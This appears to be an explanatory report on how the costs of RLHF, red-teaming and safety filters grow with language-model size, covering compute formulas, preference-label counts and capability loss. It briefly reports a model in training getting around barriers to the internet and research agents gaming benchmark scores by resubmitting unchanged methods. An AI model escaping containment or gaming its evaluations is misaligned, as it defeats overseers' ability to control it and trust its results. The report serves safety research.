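# Whether RLHF, red-teaming and safety filters scale with model size, and how their costs grow

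## The three methods, and what it means for them to scale

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, written N. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters to improve its predictions on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, usually with far less data, to make the model a usable assistant.

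Pretraining gives a model knowledge but does not teach it to withhold any, and more pretraining does not change this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people preferred the answers of a post-trained OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without post-training.

Developers make models safer in three main ways. They train the model on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), attack it to find where it still fails (red-teaming), and add separate safety filters around it. All three take compute or labour. Whether their cost outgrows developers' budgets as models get larger is mostly an empirical question, but we need to define the terms before measurements can answer it.

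### One harmful request

Suppose a user asks for a poison that a coroner would miss. A model that has only been pretrained may answer, or it may write more questions like it, since either could plausibly follow the question on a web page.

RLHF changes the model itself. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a set of preference labels, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of people. Third, the language model, now called the policy, answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored its answers,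 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists up to four models used in this last step: the policy, the reward model, a reference copy of the starting model, and optionally a critic that steadies the training. The reference copy is used to calculate a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. In the poison example, the contractors rank an answer that declines above one that complies, the reward model learns the pattern, and the policy becomes more likely to decline. Because the refusal generalises from examples rather than following a list of forbidden questions, it covers requests that no contractor saw, but it also misses some that it should cover.

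Red-teaming is the search for those holes. The user might say that the poison is for a detective novel, or spread the request over a dozen messages that each look innocent. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes testers who try misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. It notes that a model may respond properly at first but fail as the user shifts the context. It also reports that Google DeepMind runs automated tests alongside manual attacks by specialist teams. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour. After finding a failure, the developer still has to train the model on it or change a filter, so the full cost of red-teaming includes these repairs.

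Filters handle what the other two methods miss. A safety classifier is a separate, often smaller model that checks the user's request, the draft answer or both, and determines whether to block. A probe does the same using the internal activations of the model being monitored. Neither changes that model. Both can also wrongly block legitimate requests, such as a toxicology student's question. This is called over-refusal, and it burdens users.

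Developers combine these methods because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes it with the usual image of Swiss cheese slices whose holes do not line up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds sandboxes and live monitoring as further layers. Combining methods makes their costs harder to account for, because the layers partly replace one another. A developer with a good filter can tolerate a model that is easier to break, and will then spend less on RLHF than one who relies on RLHF alone.

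### Three questions that get run together

People who ask whether a safety method "scales" may want to know whether it still works on a larger model, whether it costs more in absolute terms, or whether it takes a larger share of the budget. A method can scale in one of these senses but not in another.

Hou and colleagues applied the same RLHF recipe to policies of increasing size, using a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% at 9 billion parameters to 1.9% at 200 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and science questions, so the result does not directly concern refusals. It also measures effectiveness, not cost. Training the 200-billion-parameter policy takes roughly 22 times as many operations per token as training the 9-billion-parameter one, regardless of the gain.

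A single measure can capture both a method's effectiveness and its resource use if the safety target is fixed. The preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the alignment burden as the amount of a specified resource that a given method needs to bring a model of a given size from a specified starting point to a fixed safety target. A method that works less well on larger models therefore has a higher burden on them. If the method never reaches the target, however much of the resource it uses, the burden has no finite measured value and its growth rate can't be reported. This happened with one training recipe in Canale's data.

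Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden. One can count the distinct failures that a fixed red-teaming procedure finds on a fixed budget, record the safety data or compute needed to hit the target, or measure the capability the model loses in reaching it (the alignment tax). Each measure can mislead. For example, the failure count depends on the attackers' skill, so a weak red team will find few failures in a strong model and underestimate the work needed to fix it.

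### Exponents and the break-even point

The simplest useful description of a growing cost is a power law:

cost = a·N^α

Here a sets the level of the cost, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it grows with model size. Doubling the model's size multiplies the cost by 2^α, which is about 1.5 for α = 0.6, 2 for α = 1 and about 2.3 for α = 1.2. If α is 0, the cost does not depend on size, and if α is negative, the cost falls as models get larger. The law is a straight line with slope α on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers estimate α by applying the method to models of several sizes until each meets the same target, then fitting a line to the costs.

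A scaling exponent depends on which resource is counted. Training a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, takes about 6 × N × tokens operations, where N is the number of parameters. If training examples stay the same length, a safety method's exponent in compute is therefore its exponent in examples plus one. A method that needs the same number of examples at every model size has an exponent of 0 in examples and 1 in compute. Canale makes a similar correction for counts of failures. If the number of failures grows as N^0.5 and the resources needed to repair each one grow as N, the total grows as N^1.5.

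The share of budget is the safety cost divided by some stated budget. Suppose that the budget follows a power law too, b·N^β. Then

share = (a/b)·N^(α − β)

and the share rises if α is greater than β, falls if it is smaller, and stays put if they are equal. So β is the break-even exponent. It is a property of the budget and has nothing to do with safety, and arguments about whether safety "keeps up" often go wrong by leaving it unstated.

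The break-even exponent is 1 when the budget is proportional to N. The compute needed to run a dense model on one token is roughly proportional to N. So is pretraining compute when every model in a family is trained on the same amount of text, as in Pythia, a set of open research models whose developers used 300 billion tokens at every size.

Training compute grows roughly as N², where N is the number of parameters, when training data grows in proportion to model size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best use of a given amount of compute, and concluded that every doubling of parameters should go with a doubling of training tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × tokens, so if tokens are proportional to N, compute grows as N². The paper's three estimation methods found that the best model size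 grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, so compute grows as N to the power 2.0, 2.04 or 2.17.

Actual developers do not follow either rule closely. *Open-weight models*, a digest of Epoch AI's research on models that anyone can download, reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in these models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were using 20 times the ratio implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' work. In Epoch AI's table of open models, the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Meta's Llama 2 both trained on 2 trillion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to size. The 70-billion version of Llama 3 then trained on 15 trillion, so compute rose almost tenfold between the two generations while N stayed the same. A break-even exponent of 2 is therefore a fair description of compute-optimal training but a poor guide to any one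 developer's history.

### A model 100 times larger

If a model becomes 100 times larger, a budget proportional to N grows 100-fold and one proportional to N² grows 10,000-fold. The table gives the multiple by which the safety cost and its two shares change, assuming the power law holds over that whole range.

| Exponent α | Safety cost | Share of a budget that grows as N | Share of a budget that grows as N² |
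|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 251 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

If N grows 100-fold, a safety bill that scales with an exponent of 0.6 grows 16-fold, but its share of a budget proportional to N falls to 0.16 of what it was. At an exponent of 1.2, whether the share rises or falls depends on how the budget grows, so reports that safety costs are "exploding" and "vanishing" could both describe the same developer. A developer that used to spend $10,000 on safety and $1 million on the model, a share of 1%, would now spend about $2.5 million on safety. If the budget grew in proportion to N, it is now $100 million, and the share has risen to 2.5%. If it grew as N², it is $10 billion, and the share has fallen to 0.025%.

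A method's starting share of the budget matters as well as its exponent. With α at 1.2 and a budget proportional to N, a share that starts at 1% reaches 10% only when the model is 100,000 times larger. An exponent slightly above break-even eventually becomes a problem, but that may happen only at sizes nobody will ever build. A method can also become impractical while its share of the budget falls, if it depends on scarce labor. The extra $2.5 million in the example would easily buy compute, but if it has to pay for virologists who can judge a dangerous answer, there may not be 251 times as many of them to hire.

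Even when the scaling exponents are known, a safety method's share of the budget depends on which budget is used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide error bars. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A safety method that costs 10% as much as OpenAI's final training runs would therefore take about 1% of its research and development compute spending. Critics will prefer the 10% figure and companies the 1% figure, and either is correct if the budget it refers to is stated.

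Post-training compute is also a shifting denominator for safety costs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, but developers began to scale up post-training quickly around September 2024 to improve reasoning. Because much of the new compute goes toward improving capability, growth in post-training is weak evidence of growth in safety spending.

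### One-off, per-release and per-use costs

RLHF is mainly a one-off cost. The developer pays it when training a model, and the result serves every later user. Red-teaming recurs with each release, since a new version, a new tool or a changed filter can open holes that earlier tests did not cover. Filtering recurs with every use. If training for safety costs T, a round of tests costs E and filtering one query costs F, then a model with R releases and Q queries costs

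T + R·E + Q·F

over its life. Popularity decides which term dominates. With invented but not absurd numbers, $1 million of safety training and a hundredth of a cent per filtered query, filtering overtakes training after 10 billion queries.

It makes sense to compare the compute used for safety training with that used for pretraining, and the compute used for filtering with that used to serve the model. If a filter with 1 billion parameters processes every token that a model with 100 billion parameters processes, it adds about 1% to the operations. If the model grows tenfold and the filter stays the same size, the overhead drops to 0.1%, but if both grow tenfold, it stays at 1%. The overhead therefore depends on whether a small filter is still effective for a much larger model.

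Testing fits the formula least well. Kumari reports that companies now evaluate models throughout development and again after release, and that short lists of standard questions are no longer enough to test models that use tools and carry out long tasks. The amount to test grows with what a model can do, even if N stays fixed. Testing can also cause delays, which a count of operations doesn't measure. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI says it asks for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and that this slows its releases. It also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around the barriers between it and the internet.

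### Larger in what respect

Scale can refer to parameter count, training compute or capability, which usually rise together but don't always. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as had been used for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. They trained it on over four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests.

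Parameter count has since become ambiguous, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's table lists DeepSeek-V3 with about 670 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Kimi K2, released half a year later, has a trillion in total and 32 billion active. From the first model to the second, N rose by half if it counts total parameters, but fell by about 14% if it counts active ones. A cost that rose between the two would therefore get a positive exponent with the total count and a negative exponent with the active count. The formula for training compute should use the active count, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, close to the table's figure. Using the total count would give a result about 18 times too high.

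The exponent for a cost depends on whether its growth is measured against model size or training compute. If compute grows as N², where N is model size, a cost that grows as N^1.2 grows as compute to the power 0.6. The break-even exponent for a training-compute budget also halves, from 2 to 1, so the comparison gives the same result as long as both exponents use the same axis. Comparing the 0.6 from one paper with the 2 from another makes safety costs appear to grow more slowly, relative to the budget, than they do.

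Capability has no such conversion formula, and it is arguably the axis that matters most, because a model's power to do harm comes from what it can do. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If GPT-5 were also the more expensive of the two to make safe, safety cost would fall with scale when plotted against compute and rise when plotted against coding ability.

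## What RLHF costs in labels, compute and lost capability

A preference label costs about the same whether a small model or a large one wrote the answers, but training on each token costs more with a larger model. RLHF can also reduce a model's capability, a loss known as the alignment tax.

### What grows with the model

Running a dense model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. Suppose that the policy has N parameters and that the reward model and the critic have R each. For every token in a reinforcement learning episode, the work is roughly:

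| Step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the answer | 2N |
| The reference copy computes its own probabilities, for the KL penalty | 2N |
| The policy trains on the result | 6N |
| The reward model scores the answer | 2R |
| The critic predicts the score, then trains on its error | 8R |

The total compute is 10N + 10R, where N is the number of parameters in the policy and R is the number in each of the reward model and critic. Ouyang and colleagues kept R at 6 billion while training policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to make InstructGPT, the RLHF version of GPT-3. For the largest policy, the reward model and critic added only about 3% to the compute. With 175 billion parameters each, they would have roughly doubled it. The researchers cited this extra compute and unstable training as reasons not to use a larger reward model.

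Memory follows a similar pattern. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the models being trained (the policy and the critic) and 2 bytes per parameter for the frozen ones (the reference copy and the reward model). At those rates, InstructGPT's four models needed about 3.3 terabytes, and four models of 175 billion parameters each would have needed 6.3 terabytes.

The number of labels grows with N only if the developer decides to buy more. Ouyang and colleagues used one set of labels and one reward model for all three policies, although the largest had over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the power law, the exponent was 0 for labels and close to 1 for reinforcement learning.

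Later developers changed the algorithm, which changed how much compute RLHF takes but not how fast that compute grows with model size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a switch to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO needs no critic, and no reward model to score answers during training. Meta found that it took less compute on large models than PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, and gave better results.

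Meta still trained a reward model, which it used to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt. This sampling takes more compute than training on the selected answers. If the reward model is as large as the policy, writing and scoring 20 answers takes about 80N operations for each token of the selected answer, while training on that token takes 6N. For its previous generation, described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled this way only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the answers it had selected, so they needed no sampling of their own.

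### InstructGPT's bill

InstructGPT's figures date from 2022 and are no longer current, but few developers have published anything as complete since. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. Each is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the 175-billion-parameter model to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, for a total of 64.9, or 1.8% of pretraining. In its public description of the models, OpenAI said the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggested that so little training can only "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had.

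Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to training on ordinary pretraining text rather than on preferences. The team ran 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, and mixed in eight times as many examples of pretraining text to protect the model's other abilities. If each example filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, the added text came to 4.2 billion tokens, and training 175 billion parameters on it took about 51 petaflop/s-days. The episodes, at 10N + 10R operations per token, took at most 11. Both numbers are upper limits, and their sum is close to the 60 the team reported, so the split is probably about right.

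Training the reward model took almost no compute by comparison. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Even if every prompt had nine full-length answers, training the 6-billion-parameter reward model on them for one pass would have taken about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day.

The 1.8% leaves out the contractors' pay, the engineers and the trial runs. Jan Leike, who co-led the team behind InstructGPT, included these in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and estimated the total at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, a guess he called "pretty rough". If he is right, labour and engineering cost more than the compute. He also thought that most of the cost was independent of model size, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. RLHF also delays a model's release, by a time that hardly depends on N. His team took about nine months to complete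 the whole pipeline the first time, but by the time he wrote, a team that could reuse the code and data needed about three.

The 1.8% also doesn't include teaching the model when to refuse, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later work. OpenAI told the contractors who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness, and the finished models usually followed an instruction even when the result could do harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size.

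### Why the share falls, and what would stop it

Let P be the number of tokens in the reinforcement learning episodes, M the number of pretraining tokens mixed in with them, and D the number of tokens in the original pretraining. If the reward model is small enough to ignore, then

share = (10·N·P + 6·N·M) / (6·N·D) = (10P + 6M) / (6D)

and N cancels. For InstructGPT, P was about 0.5 billion and M about 4.2 billion, and 3,640 petaflop/s-days implies that D was about 300 billion. The formula then gives 1.7%, against the 1.65% that the reported 60 petaflop/s-days come to.

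RLHF's compute falls as a share of pretraining compute in larger models only because developers pretrain those models on more text. If the number of pretraining tokens, D, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the share falls as 1/N. InstructGPT's recipe would then use about 0.02% of the pretraining compute of a model 100 times the size of GPT-3. If D is the same for every model size, as it was in Pythia, the share stays at 1.8%. Giving the reward model and critic as many parameters as the policy would raise the constant from 10 to 20 but would not change how the share scales with model size in either case.

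The share rises only if P or M grows faster than D. P grows partly because labels have to be collected repeatedly. As Meta's researchers improved the Llama 2 chat model, its answers drifted away from those the reward model had been trained to score, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. They therefore collected new labels on the latest model's answers before each new round, and trained five successive versions. For Llama 3 they ran six rounds. P also grows because examples get longer. The average example in the preference data grew from about 800 tokens for Llama 2 to about 1,040 for Llama 3, an increase of 30%, and Meta's researchers made their prompts more complex as the model improved.

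These increases are all much smaller than the growth in pretraining text, which rose 7.5-fold from Llama 2 to Llama 3. If each preference example became 30% longer over the same period, a developer would have needed almost six times as many examples to keep the ratio of preference data to pretraining text constant.

The formula's larger weakness is that it holds effort fixed and assumes that the same P makes a larger model equally safe. Hou and colleagues found smaller gains on larger policy models, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

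### How many labels, and what more of them buy

Published label counts are hard to compare because developers count different things. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, whereas InstructGPT's count is 33,000 ranked prompts. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so InstructGPT's rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted if they shuffled the pairs and treated them as independent. A ranking of nine is therefore worth much less than 36 separate judgements.

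Public datasets brought Meta's total for Llama 2 to 2.9 million preference comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta published the composition of its preference data (82% general English, 7% coding, and the rest multilingual, reasoning and tool use) but no total. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives full counts for models of 6.9 billion parameters, whose post-training followed that of OLMo 3, a fully open model. It used 2.15 million example conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety. Training on the conversations covered about 4 billion tokens over two passes, compared with 550 billion in pretraining, so it took about 0.7% as much compute as pretraining.

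The number of comparisons collected does not rise with model size. Meta collected at least as many for a 70-billion-parameter model as OpenAI had for a 175-billion-parameter one, and Tice and colleagues used fewer than either for their small models. A developer's ambitions and budget seem to explain the numbers better than model size does. Leike argued that the high cost of a large model justifies a bigger alignment team, so spending on alignment may rise with model size even if larger models are no harder to align.

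Only some labels help train a model to be safe. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, just 18% of the pairs set a safe answer against an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%. The similarity of the two answers also matters. The safety reward model agreed with Meta's annotators on 94% of the safety pairs they had marked "significantly better" and on 55% of those they had marked as nearly tied, where chance would give 50%. For Llama 3, Meta dropped pairs with similar answers from training. If better models write answers that are harder to tell apart, developers will pay for more labels they don't use.

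*The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, gives a range of $0.30 to $0.67 per preference pair and credits the upper figure to Lee and colleagues (2024). At those rates, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost between $430,000 and $950,000, excluding management and quality control. The prices are second-hand and may be too low for Llama 2, whose annotators wrote their own prompts and held conversations of about four turns. Even if the true prices were three times as high, the total would be in the low millions.

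Doubling the number of labels improves a reward model's accuracy by a small and variable amount. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that each doubling added 1.1% on summarisation, up to about 65,000 examples. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Accuracy rose most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, by 2.4–4.7% per doubling. If these figures are percentage points, gaining 5 points would take about twice as many labels at 4.7 per doubling and 23 times as many at 1.1.

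In all four datasets, doubling the number of labels helped larger reward models less than smaller ones. On RewardBench, a broader test with tasks outside the training data, more labels often did not help and sometimes hurt, and training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from another widely used set. Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy when the data ran out at 2.9 million comparisons, but Meta tested mostly on fresh labels of the kind it had trained on. Shen and colleagues also found that more data helped on that kind of test. Together, these results suggest that additional labels keep helping, by a declining amount, only if they are relevant to the tasks being tested.

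### Paying a model to label

Developers can avoid much of the cost of human labelling by having a language model choose the better answer. This replaces human labour, which does not depend on the size of the model being trained, with compute that grows with the size of the labelling model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, reading all 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected would take only about 0.02% of the compute used to pretrain the largest Llama 2.

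AI labels are cheap enough to replace most human ones, but the price of commercial models can still limit how developers use them. The title of *The Economics of Alignment* puts the saving from AI labels at a factor of 11, which would mean about 6 cents a pair instead of 67, but the post is weak evidence for such a precise figure. *TaP* (2025), which built a Chinese preference dataset, used language models to judge pairs of answers. GPT-4 was so expensive that the team used it only on prompts GPT-4 had written, and five open models labelled the rest. The team also chose to compare answers in pairs rather than score each one separately because this gave more precise labels, although it cost more.

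Cheap labels also have to be accurate enough to train on. In 2023, Meta's researchers asked GPT-4 to pick the better answer in their own test pairs. On safety, it agreed with their annotators 58% of the time, against 64.5% for the reward model they had trained to do this. Current models would presumably do better. Shen and colleagues say in their summary that they could reverse 30% of the labels at random before accuracy suffered much, but their table shows that one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its peak accuracy at that level. If the peak was around 70%, that leaves 55%. Random errors also do less harm than repeated ones, because they tend to cancel out. A model that labels a million pairs may make the same mistake throughout, and the reward model will learn it.

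Llama 3 shows a limit to replacing human labels with model output when training the largest models. Most of its post-training data came from models. Meta's researchers found synthetic coding data cheaper than intensive human annotation and not limited by the annotators' expertise. They also relied on synthetic data for very long documents, which people found too tedious to read. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when trained on coding data from a larger, better model. The 405-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on its own output, and sometimes got worse, until the researchers ran the code it generated and kept only what worked. Developers of small models can therefore use a larger model for supervision, but the developer of the largest model needs another source of correct answers. Safety questions usually have no automatic check comparable to running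 code.

### Paying a model to do the research

Besides collecting labels, someone has to work out which data and training method will fix a given failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this task to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and chose a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for each. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, received scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions, and the researchers disqualified any method that measurably reduced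 general capability.

The best method for each of the ten failures also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers in the comparison received $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960 plus GPU time, and one researcher working the full eight hours on a single idea cost $1,200.

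The quality comparison is weaker than the price comparison. The 28 researchers each proposed a method but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The agents also cheated at times, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs.

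The compute needed to search for a method depends on the size of the model used. About 150 attempts at half an hour each take 75 GPU-hours on a small model, and the same search on a model 100 times larger would take about 7,500. If a method found on a small model works on a large one, the developer needs to run the search only once, on the small model. Chen and colleagues tested this on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. This is encouraging, but the difference in size between a 2-billion-parameter model and a frontier one is far greater. They also ran 12 agents for a week directly on a 72-billion-parameter model, and the agents reduced all ten failures together.

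In a further experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 itself. With about 2,400 training examples, they brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Published open recipes use 100 to 1,000 times more data for alignment, though they have much broader aims than fixing ten measured failures. If small, well-chosen datasets work this well elsewhere, the size of the million-label datasets of 2023 was due more to how developers worked at the time than to what the models needed.

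The agents depended on people to define the failures and to build and check benchmarks for them. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Human labour therefore shifted from inventing fixes towards measurement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no reliable measure of success, and that automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where that danger is smaller, so their $4 an hour should not be read as the price of alignment research in general.

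### Reinforcement learning that needs no preferences

A large and growing part of post-training uses reinforcement learning without any preference labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes training with verifiable rewards, where a simple fixed rule scores the answer instead of a model. The rule may compare the result with a known solution, run code, or check that the answer meets a stated constraint. After DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, the method became a standard way to train models that work through a problem before answering.

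This training needs no annotators or reward model. It teaches a model to do tasks such as arithmetic correctly but doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests, so its compute should be counted under capability training rather than RLHF.

Training a model to reason can indirectly raise the cost of preference training. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, which require more compute if preference training includes them. Better reasoning has not made models safer by default. Wang and colleagues conclude that leading reasoning models often have comparable or greater weaknesses in safety, robustness and privacy than earlier models, and they cite several studies in which reasoning models made up facts more often. Some struggled to recognise questions that have no answer. A developer who wants a reasoning model to behave as well as its predecessor may therefore have to pay for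 some of the alignment work again.

### The capability lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 before and after RLHF on standard language tasks, at three model sizes. The table gives the change in score after RLHF, with a few worked examples in each prompt. DROP and SQuAD test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, and the last row tests translation from French to English. All scores are on scales of 0 to 100.

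| Test | RLHF alone: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pretraining text mixed in: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| SQuAD | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model lost the most on all four tests and the middle one lost the least. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the losses and turned some into gains, but it helped less when the model had no worked examples to follow. On DROP without examples, the 175-billion-parameter model still scored 12 points below GPT-3, and the smallest model only 3 points below.

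Ouyang and colleagues tried a remedy that needs less compute, which was to hold the policy closer to where it had started. They raised the KL penalty on the smallest model to 100 times its usual strength, but the losses remained. Adding pretraining text worked, and one setting for its weight served all three sizes. On the estimate above, it accounted for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning, or about 1.4% of pretraining compute. That is usually a good trade for a developer, because the extra training compute is spent once, while lost capability affects every query. Leike suggested measuring the remaining loss, or "tax", by the extra compute needed to make up for it in use. If a model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its old performance, the tax is 100%.

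Results from three model sizes and one training recipe are not enough to establish a trend, and other evidence from the same year suggests the opposite. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that RLHF made small models worse on standard tests but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Leike also noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. The size of the alignment tax seems to depend at least as much on the training recipe as on model size.

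More recent work tries to avoid the tax by starting alignment during pretraining. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data, making up about 1% of all tokens. They then tested the models on questions where an AI assistant must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Before any post-training, the added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the share was 9% for the model trained with the documents and 34% for the one without. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

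If the documents stay at 1% of tokens, they take 1% of pretraining compute at every model size. Adding them only in the last tenth of training captured most of the benefit and took about 0.1% of the compute. The documents must also be written, but one set can serve models of any size. The test was narrow. It used written choices between two options, which are weak evidence of how a model acts in a long task. The documents also described scenarios from the same questions that produced the headline result, although misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents.

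Neither of the 2026 experiments measures how capability loss changes with model size. Tice and colleagues trained only at 6.9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its capability loss was statistically clear, so methods with small losses could pass. OpenAI's and Anthropic's comparisons across sizes both date from 2022, before reasoning models existed, and they differ on whether the loss grows or shrinks with size.

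## Whether reward models keep up with larger models

Ouyang and colleagues saved compute by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. This works only if a small reward model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones when a much larger model writes them.

### How labels become scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. This number, r(x, y), is the score of answer y to prompt x. To fit it to preference labels, they assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

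P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the label a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

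The labels constrain the reward model's scores only for answers similar to those the labellers saw. Reinforcement learning then searches for any high-scoring answers, so it favours answers the model overrates as well as good ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and had a small reward model pick the best of its answers. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge". From 100 it picked one about the swirling air of a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high. A larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. From 30,000 answers the small model picked a pothole, which the larger model scored 0.55. Because results for single questions are this erratic, the researchers averaged over many questions.

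Random error alone would not make true quality fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any increase in the score reflects better quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

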